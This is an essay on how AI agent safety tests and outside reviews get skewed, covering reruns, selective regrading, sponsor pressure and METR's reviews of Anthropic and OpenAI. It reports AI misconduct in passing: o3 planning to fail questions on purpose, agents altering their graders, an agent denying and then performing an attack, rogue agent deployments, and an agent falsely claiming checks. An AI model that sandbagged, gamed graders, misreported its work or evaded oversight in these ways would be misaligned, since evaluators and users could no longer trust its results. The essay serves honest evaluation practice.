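The table has three unexplained games because the published figures don't quite agree. The results chapter counts 19 games with assumptions that favour China and two with assumptions that favour Taiwan. The appendix lists 18 and one, and these counts fit the total of 24. The chapter also mentions 13 stalemates but classifies only 12. Readers can spot these slips because the team published a list of every game.

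The series has other weaknesses. According to the summary, the same rules applied from the first game to the last, but the methods chapter describes slight changes along the way. For instance, the team adjusted the forces after players with experience of the Pacific pointed out that the US navy always keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea. When a result was unclear at the end of play, the staff sometimes played a few more turns without the outside players. The staff also scored every outcome themselves.

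The team also chose which scenarios to play. It had identified 25 uncertain assumptions, and two settings for each would give about 33.5 million combinations. China's two victories in 24 games therefore don't estimate its chances in a war. The stronger evidence is that the main finding held through most of the team's attempts to overturn it, and that the team reported which assumptions did overturn it. For *Lights Out?*, a later study of a Chinese blockade, CSIS ran 26 games with a wide variety of scenarios.

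### Stopping at the first clean run

Suppose a team reruns an agent's test suite until it gets a clean result, then reports only that result. Each run has an independent 60% chance of exposing a failure, and nobody changes the agent between runs. The chance that five runs in a row all expose a failure is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so the team has about a 92% chance of getting a clean result within five runs. On average, it will need 2.5 runs to get one.

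| Share of runs that show a failure | Clean run on the first try | Within three tries | Within five | Within ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 99% | More than 99% | More than 99% |
| 60% | 40% | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |

A clean report from such a team is very weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Suppose a sponsor thinks the agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 60% or 5%. A single clean run, with no retries allowed, raises the probability that the rate is 5% from 50% to 70%. A clean report from a team that allowed itself up to five tries raises it only to 52%.

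If the team also reports the two failed runs that came before its clean one, the conclusion reverses. An agent that fails 5% of the time has about a 0.2% chance of failing twice and then passing, while one that fails 60% of the time has about a 14% chance. The sponsor should now be about 98% sure that this is the worse agent.

Retries are fair in a test if users can retry too. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations distinguishes between the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds and the chance that all of them do. A programmer who can throw away bad code may need only one good attempt. A company that lets an agent handle customers' money needs every attempt to succeed. An agent that fails in 60% of runs has only a 1% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

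People can stop rerunning an exercise at a convenient moment without thinking of it as cheating. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, list three risk factors present in nearly all known cases of scientific fraud. The culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects an individual experiment to be precisely reproducible. The group thinks all three clearly apply to wargaming, but adds that they don't prove anyone has cheated.

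Evaluators can also rerun an agent test until the result is acceptable. Agent tests are easy to repeat, but everybody expects an agent to behave a little differently each time, so a failure that disappears on the second try doesn't look suspicious.

### Choosing the luckiest model

A developer can get the same effect by testing many versions of a model once each. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few companies could privately test many versions there and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

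If all 27 variants had been equally good, luck alone would still have put the highest scorer about two standard errors above its true level, on average. The variants presumably differed in quality, so some of the winner's lead would have been real. It makes sense for a company to release its best variant, but it shouldn't use the same votes both to pick the winner and to report how good it is.

The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study. They had promised to tighten their rules a few weeks earlier, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation and differed from the public release. A leaderboard can remove most of the advantage by discarding the private votes and scoring the released model on new ones.

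The same problem arises when a developer trains several versions of an agent, gives each a safety test and releases the one with the fewest violations. That version is probably among the safer ones, but its score likely makes it look safer than it is. The developer needs to test it again on new runs and report those results.

### Looking for bugs only in the bad runs

When an agent fails a test, its developers tend to look for flaws in the test. They often find some, as Anthropic did with CORE-Bench. Even if every correction is right, the final result can still be wrong if nobody checks the successful runs as carefully.

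Suppose an agent fails 30 of 100 runs, and a network fault disrupted one in five of both the failed and the clean runs. The team investigates only the 30 failures, finds the fault in six and discards those six. The agent's failure rate is now 24 out of 94, or about 26%. If the team had also checked the 70 clean runs, it would have found the fault in 14 and discarded those too, and the rate would have been 24 out of 80, or 30%. Checking only the failures makes the agent look better than it should, even though the team had a valid reason to discard each run.

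The difference can be larger if the fault kept the agent from reaching data it might have misused. Most of the disrupted runs will then be clean, and a team that studies only failures will never notice them. Regrading only the failures also favours the agent, because an AI judge with wide discretion may change about one outcome in seven when it grades the same runs again.

Testers hoping for an alarming result can make the opposite mistake. They may accept every violation without checking it and search the clean runs for reasons the agent didn't misbehave. The scoring error that made OpenAI's o1 appear to scheme would have gone uncorrected if nobody had questioned a result that matched what the researchers were looking for.

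### Changing the prompt or the model after a failure

After a bad result, a tester may add a sentence to the agent's instructions and run the test again. For example, if the agent emailed customers who never consented to marketing, the new sentence might tell it to check for consent. The second result is relevant only if the developer will ship the agent with that sentence, because otherwise the test was run on an agent that nobody will use.

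The tester wrote the new prompt to fix the scenario that had just gone wrong. Even when the developer ships that prompt, it may not stop an agent from sharing medical records or issuing an improper refund. The tester therefore needs to try it on scenarios that weren't used to write it.

Training can fit an agent to a test in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models at Anthropic. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas raised the models' scores on that test but did not improve their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas also cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test, to about zero.

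Giving advice is quite different from facing the test's dilemmas, so that improvement is harder to dismiss as practice. But a sponsor who saw only the test scores would not know which kind of training produced them. A developer who reports a safety score should therefore also report whether the training included cases similar to those in the test.

Wargame players also learn from repetition, and Cancian and colleagues point out that what they learn in one game may influence the result of the next. A commander who succeeds in defending an island on the third attempt may have found a better defence, or may just have learned where this enemy lands. Playing against an opponent with a new plan would help show which.

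### Rules for throwing out a run

Before testing starts, a team should write down what will void a run. The list might include a tool that was offline, data that failed to load or a crash in the harness. The sandbox faults that led Voroshilov to discard pilot runs would also belong on it. Odd behaviour by the agent should not void a run, since that may be what the test is meant to find. Ideally, the person who applies the list won't know whether the agent passed.

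No list will cover every fault. When an unexpected one turns up, the team can write a new rule, apply it to every run so far, and report the results with and without the voided runs. This takes time and discards some usable data, because the fault may not have affected every run in which it occurred. But it prevents separate arguments about each run, in which the people who want a clean result usually push harder.

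Checking clean runs as carefully as failures takes more time. Suppose 1,000 runs produce 30 apparent failures and 970 clean results. If a reviewer can read 30 transcripts in a day, the failures take one day and the clean runs take more than a month. The team can read a random sample of the clean runs instead, but the sample has to be fairly large. If the team reads 100 and finds no missed failures, then at 95% confidence up to about 3% of all the clean runs could still contain one, which is about 29 runs, nearly as many as the failures already on record.

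The team should also decide in advance how many runs it will do, or at least keep and report every run. Extra runs are welcome if the original ones stay in the total. Some critics will quote the worst figure, which may worry whoever has to defend the product. But if the team reports that an agent failed three of its first five runs and two of the next 50 after a repair, readers can judge whether the repair worked.

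Finally, the team can keep some scenarios hidden from anyone who trains the model, writes its prompts or chooses between variants. Someone has to write these scenarios and then leave them unused, and outsiders can't inspect them in advance without some risk of a leak. The scenarios also become less useful with reuse. If the agent fails on them and the developer makes changes and tries again, the developer has begun to fit the agent to them too. A report should therefore say how many times the developer has used them.

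### Ending early and coming back later

Some restarts happen only because the schedule includes a later phase. Rubel's remedy of ending a game early and continuing it in a later one requires organisations to plan a whole series of games. In the essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, he suggests that organisations could instead stop requiring each game to meet a fixed list of objectives, and check whether a year's games together covered the most important ones. He accepts that the games would meet fewer objectives, but thinks greater confidence in the results would more than make up for it.

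A follow-on game would have been difficult in Millennium Challenge because the dates for live forces were fixed, but a follow-on test is much easier to run with an agent. Suppose a task has five stages and the agent deletes the customer database in the second. The tester can end the run there and record the failure, then restore the database and test the last three stages separately from a prepared starting point. A good result in those stages is useful, but the agent has still failed the whole task.

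## Sponsors, reports and outside review

Whoever can order a rerun can usually also decide what a test is for and what its report will say. A wargame therefore comes under pressure months before the first move, when somebody sets its objectives, and again after the last move, when somebody writes up the results.

### The three witches

In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) names three groups who can ruin a game by interfering: the director's superiors, the senior players, and the sponsor with the sponsor's chain of command. He allows that many of them mean well, but they outrank the director, seldom know how to design a game, and often believe they already have the answer.

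Superiors who once ran games lose the skill after years of managing the people who run them. Downes-Martin saw one such superior and the sponsor's representative force changes on a major game halfway through, over the director's objections. Analysts could no longer compare events before and after the changes, and the sponsor lost information it needed.

Senior players know the subject of the game but rarely know game design. Downes-Martin saw a retired three-star officer redesign a game while playing it, which damaged the results for the four-star officer who had commissioned it. He advises directors to recruit senior players early, take their good ideas while there is still time to use them, and find someone else if they won't agree to play the game as designed.

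Some sponsors want a game to support an answer they have already chosen. Others are too busy to take part and leave everything to their staff, who may misunderstand them. One sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin what the sponsor's top priority was. He refused to go on until he had met the sponsor, who flatly contradicted the staff.

If a superior insists on changing a running game, Downes-Martin wants the director to explain the likely damage briefly, point out that the game report must record who demanded the change and how it affected the results, and obey only a direct order. The warning may do more good than the record, since few senior officers want a report to name them as the person who spoiled a game. But a director has to be secure enough to give it. Downes-Martin says the conflict of interest goes away when directors have no career stake in the outcome and the sponsor doesn't control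 their funding. A test team inside an AI company can hardly meet the second condition, because the company that pays the team also sells the model.

### Finding out what the sponsor wants

Downes-Martin's main defence is an interview of about an hour with the sponsor in person, before anyone designs anything. The director asks four questions in a fixed order:

1. What do you want?
2. Why do you want it?
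3. Why don't you have it?
4. When are you rotating out of here?

The director doesn't argue with the first answer. The second question takes the longest, because the director keeps asking why each answer matters. In a game about sea bases, which let forces operate from ships instead of foreign ports, the sponsor said a sea base was easier to protect than a land base. When the director asked why, he said it was easier to disperse, and that he wanted to keep his options as flexible as possible. A designer who knows this will make sure the players can disperse the ships.

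The third question uncovers office politics, hidden agendas and earlier attempts that failed. The fourth sets the deadline. Most senior officers hold a post for only a year or two, and if the report arrives after the sponsor has left, there may be no one who wants it. The director then writes one to three pages in complete sentences for the sponsor to sign or correct. The signed document makes it harder for anyone to decide after a bad result that the game was about something else.

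The same questions work at a software company. Suppose a product head asks the test team to confirm that a bookkeeping agent is "safe". When the team asks why, she says a large customer wants evidence that the agent won't pay fraudulent invoices. The company doesn't have that evidence because an earlier test found such payments and nobody fixed the cause. The launch is in three weeks. The team now knows what to test, which answer the sponsor hopes for, and that a bad result will come too late for a proper repair.

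### Discussions reported as games

In the essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, Rubel gives a simple way to spot a discussion labelled as a wargame. Its report describes what people said, rather than the plans, battles and decisions that a report on a real game would describe. The report often introduces these comments with the words "The game demonstrated", although nothing took place that could have demonstrated anything.

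AI testers can apply this to their own reports. If a team asks an agent whether it would pay a suspicious invoice and the agent says no, the team has only held a discussion. Mythos 5 told questioners that an attack was out of bounds and then carried it out, so such answers are poor evidence of what an agent will do.

Rubel thought careful design would prevent the discussions that arise from vague objectives. Others arise because a sponsor wants to control the output. For these, he proposed that the Defense Department or, failing that, Congress set up a "wargaming inspector general" to observe, criticise and report on major games. The inspector would have to attend the planning as well as the play, since a sponsor who has chosen the scenario and the participants may not need to interfere later.

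Twenty years after Rubel's essay, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported more basic problems. Defence organisations struggled to get information about past wargames, and the armed services had no standard education or qualifications for wargamers. An inspector without access to earlier reports would find it hard to compare a game with earlier ones.

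Downes-Martin and colleagues, a working group of military operations researchers, advise letting the sponsor play Red, where they can do little harm, but never letting them play Blue or adjudicate. A sponsor on Blue can steer a favourite concept to success, and one who adjudicates can rule that it worked. A sponsor on Red is supposed to break the concept but could still go easy on it, so Red also needs players who won't. In the bookkeeping company, the product head could invent fake invoices while other people wrote the scoring rules.

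The group also wants an independent review board with real power to examine a game's objectives, assumptions, adjudication and analysis. The leaders of the design, control and analysis teams should each write down how the assumptions affected the game. To help the sponsor accept the result, the group advises fitting a game to the sponsor's preconceptions as far as possible without letting them drive the design. This advice is riskier, because a director under pressure will find it hard to tell when the preconceptions have started to drive the design.

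An honest report also has to be read. One obstacle the group lists is that people rarely read the full report and prefer the briefing given right after play, which the group calls analytically invalid. A restriction that appears only on page 90 may never reach the person making the decision.

### Developers as their own sponsors

AI developers often commission, run and report their own tests, so the sponsor, the director and the director's superiors may all work for the same company. In May 2025, OpenAI published a frank account of how this can go wrong. On 25 April it had released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

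The update had scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, so the testers had only an impression to weigh against several good results. The company released the update and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the other results are good.

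This could happen without anyone suppressing a finding. In any large group of testers, at least one will probably feel uneasy about each release, and a company can't stop for every vague doubt. But it can record how many testers objected, what bothered them and why the managers went ahead. If the same doubt turns up in the next three releases, somebody may think to build a test for it.

Pressure can also affect a single phrase. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that also investigated the July incidents,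 calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two, which readers learned only because an outsider had seen both versions.

### How one outside review worked

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by its own stress-testing team and one by METR. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues did not accept every criticism, and published without waiting for agreement.

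METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. Over about ten weeks, METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and samples of test data. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on. For example, Anthropic had to say whether it had ever penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning, because a model trained that way might learn to leave such thoughts out.

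Anthropic first answered that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is the episode's best argument for outside review. Anthropic had apparently answered in good faith, but its answer to an important question was wrong or at least overconfident, and it corrected that answer because METR followed up.

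Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into the models. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, but made no changes.

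METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main concern was that Opus 4 might recognise tests, or reason toward bad ends, without writing any of it down. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. The final review doesn't show which problems the reviewers got Anthropic to fix, so readers can't judge how good Anthropic's first draft was.

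When Anthropic later revised its 2026 reports in response to criticism, METR worked around this problem by publishing its reviews of both the original and the revised versions, with an appendix on the differences.

### What reviewers could see in 2026

Reviewers got much closer to the models in 2026, on terms that varied from one job to the next.

| Review | Access | The developer's power over the text |
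|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers | Decided what to redact from its own public report |
| Risk of AI agents going rogue inside four developers (assessed February to March) | Best internal models, with their raw reasoning | No right to approve the report, but could redact its own information or leave silently |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face (August) | Six days on the premises for three investigators | Could redact, and METR would report any redaction that mattered |
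| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (October) | The internal report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic (November) | Eleven weeks on site, internal data, interviews | Could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |

In the March review, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, after Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. But METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the model, but it could not have informed the decision to release it.

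In May, METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So METR does publish disagreements, although this one was about a warning threshold rather than whether the risk was low.

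METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down. None of the companies could block the report, but each could drop out without anyone being told, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left.

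Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation concentrated on one week in July and left out the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and repair plans. Readers can learn from it how the agents behaved, but not whether the company handled the incident well.

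Giving outside reviewers more access did not make their published reports more open. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only one document for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and published everything they wrote. For the November assessment, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR discloses this in the first paragraph of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

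### Reading the logs

A log of an agent's run contains the instructions it received, every step it took and how the grader scored it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators can't make credible claims about agents without analysing such logs, because a pass or fail alone shows little about how the agent got there.

In their examples, some agents scored too high because they had found the answers to hacking exercises on blogs, copied a fix from a project's later history, or altered the code that graded them. Others scored too low. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on a set of software tasks. OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong because doing too well might count against it.

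The group's case study uses the airline version of τ-Bench, the customer-service test. An agent gets credit for a task only if it succeeds in all five attempts. The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without the faulty tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the faulty half was therefore about 1.6%, so the agents rarely succeeded in all five attempts at those tasks.

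The researchers began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed. This tends to reveal faults that lower scores but miss those that raise them, so the corrected average may be slightly too high.

The same logs showed a weakness that was not visible in the overall scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated airline customer pushed for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

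AI models have to do most of this reading, so Kirgis and colleagues want people to check the models' labels on transcripts that weren't used to write the rubric. They also advise comparing the labels with the outcomes. For instance, if agents cheat only in runs they fail anyway, cheating has not inflated the score. Several of the researchers work for organisations that make software for reading logs, and the case study used one of these products, so they have an interest in the conclusion. However, others can repeat the airline analysis and have found many of the same faults.

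Logs are of little use if nobody searches them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that the January intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6 was not discovered until August.

### Secrets, costs and leaks

Developers have real reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators access much like an employee's and has them publish their evidence and reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues similarly suggest letting approved outsiders read anonymised transcripts of logs.

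Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to rely on private verification. She took part in METR's OpenAI investigation but was writing for herself. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to check a company against. If the evidence stays private, outsiders can't help develop one. Her argument is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous, because that is when a second opinion would help. METR says much of what Anthropic redacted in November had several plausible interpretations. Her argument is weaker for details that would mainly help a competitor. An ordinary agent test with an invented company and fake customers should contain few secrets of either kind.

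Publishing logs can also spoil a test, because future models may learn the scenario from their training data and then recognise it or know the answer. METR's 2025 review ends with a "canary", a unique string of characters that lets developers find a document and leave it out of training. This works only if developers look for the string. A safer policy is to publish the logs of retired scenarios and let reviewers read the rest in private.

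Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely is usually a better use of money than doing more runs. An AI judge reads a transcript a few times, whereas the agent had to call a model at every step to produce it. They admit that reading very long transcripts repeatedly can still be too expensive.

### Reviewers who need the developer

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw, and close personal ties to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges observes that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

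Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company, and METR took no payment from Anthropic or OpenAI for its assessments. That removes one kind of dependence, but METR still needs the companies to give it access. METR writes that this need affected the design of the four-company study, including the option to leave silently. It also set a high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

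METR said in November that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold, which shows that it will publish unwelcome findings. It also deserves credit for admitting that it dropped some milder criticisms, though outsiders cannot tell how many. Reviewers with a legal right of entry, like Rubel's inspector general, would not need to stay on good terms with the company. They would still need people who understand the models, and many of those people work for the companies or know someone who does. Until reviewers have that right, using several with different ties would help, because a company would find it more awkward to exclude all of them.

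### An honest report on 200 runs

The bookkeeping company can do a lot by itself. Before its agent pays an invoice with new bank details, it must phone the supplier on the number already on file. In each run of an invented test, the agent works through 30 genuine invoices and one that a fraudster has altered. The company's own team does 200 runs. After run 120, the product head orders a sentence added to the agent's instructions: "Check new bank details before paying."

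She would like to report that the agent has made no unchecked payments in 80 runs since this improvement, and the first scores support that claim. An outside reviewer reads 40 of the transcripts scored as clean and finds two in which the agent called the number printed on the altered invoice, where the fraudster confirmed the details. The scoring program had counted any call as a check. The team corrects the program and regrades every run.

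| | Original instructions | Extra sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Excluded: payment tool offline | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Excluded: altered invoice never loaded | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Reached step limit before opening the altered invoice | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Runs with a real opportunity to fail | 96 | 64 | 160 |
| Paid without calling anyone | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Paid after calling the fraudster | 2 | 5 | 7 |
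| All unsafe payments | 14 (15%) | 5 (8%) | 19 (12%) |

The report explains the exclusions. The team wrote the rule about the payment tool before testing began. It added the rule about missing invoices after run 60 and applied it to all 200 runs. The program had scored all 14 excluded runs as clean, so leaving them in would have made the agent look safer.

The report also lists every intervention:

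- An engineer restarted the simulated mail server during nine runs. No messages went missing, and the team kept the runs.
- The product head ordered the extra sentence over the test leader's objection. As a result, the two groups of runs tested different agents, and the 12% total describes neither.
- The team changed the scoring rule after seeing the results. This added seven unsafe payments, five of them in the second group.

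Next come the restrictions. As Van Riper did for Millennium Challenge, the team rates each by how much it weakens the conclusion.

| Restriction | Why it matters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No invoices above £10,000 | The product already sends these to a person | Minimal |
| Limit of 60 steps per run | The slowest runs are missing and may have gone differently | Moderate |
| Suppliers always answer the phone | The agent never has to decide what to do when nobody picks up | Significant |
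| The fraudster never follows up | Real fraudsters send reminders and threats | Significant |
| Only one kind of fraud | The agent never saw a bill for goods that nobody delivered | Very significant for any claim about fraud in general |

Finally, the report gives the number of runs behind each claim.

| Claim | Runs behind it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| With the original instructions, the agent paid 15% of altered invoices unsafely | 96 | Supported; the true rate could be as high as 22% |
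| With the extra sentence, it paid 8% unsafely | 64 | Supported; the true rate could be as high as 16% |
| The extra sentence made the agent safer | 160 | Uncertain; chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five |
| The agent sometimes claims to have made a call when it hasn't | 12 | Supported by four cases, too few to estimate a rate |
| The agent resists invoice fraud | 0 | Not tested |

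The upper limits use 95% confidence. An adjudication statement would add little here, because code determined every payment and only the claim about false reports needed a human reader.

The customer now knows that the agent sometimes pays fraudsters and that the extra sentence may not have fixed the problem. The product head can no longer use her headline, but she has learned what to fix. The agent needs to take the phone number from the supplier's file, and the software could enforce that before the launch.
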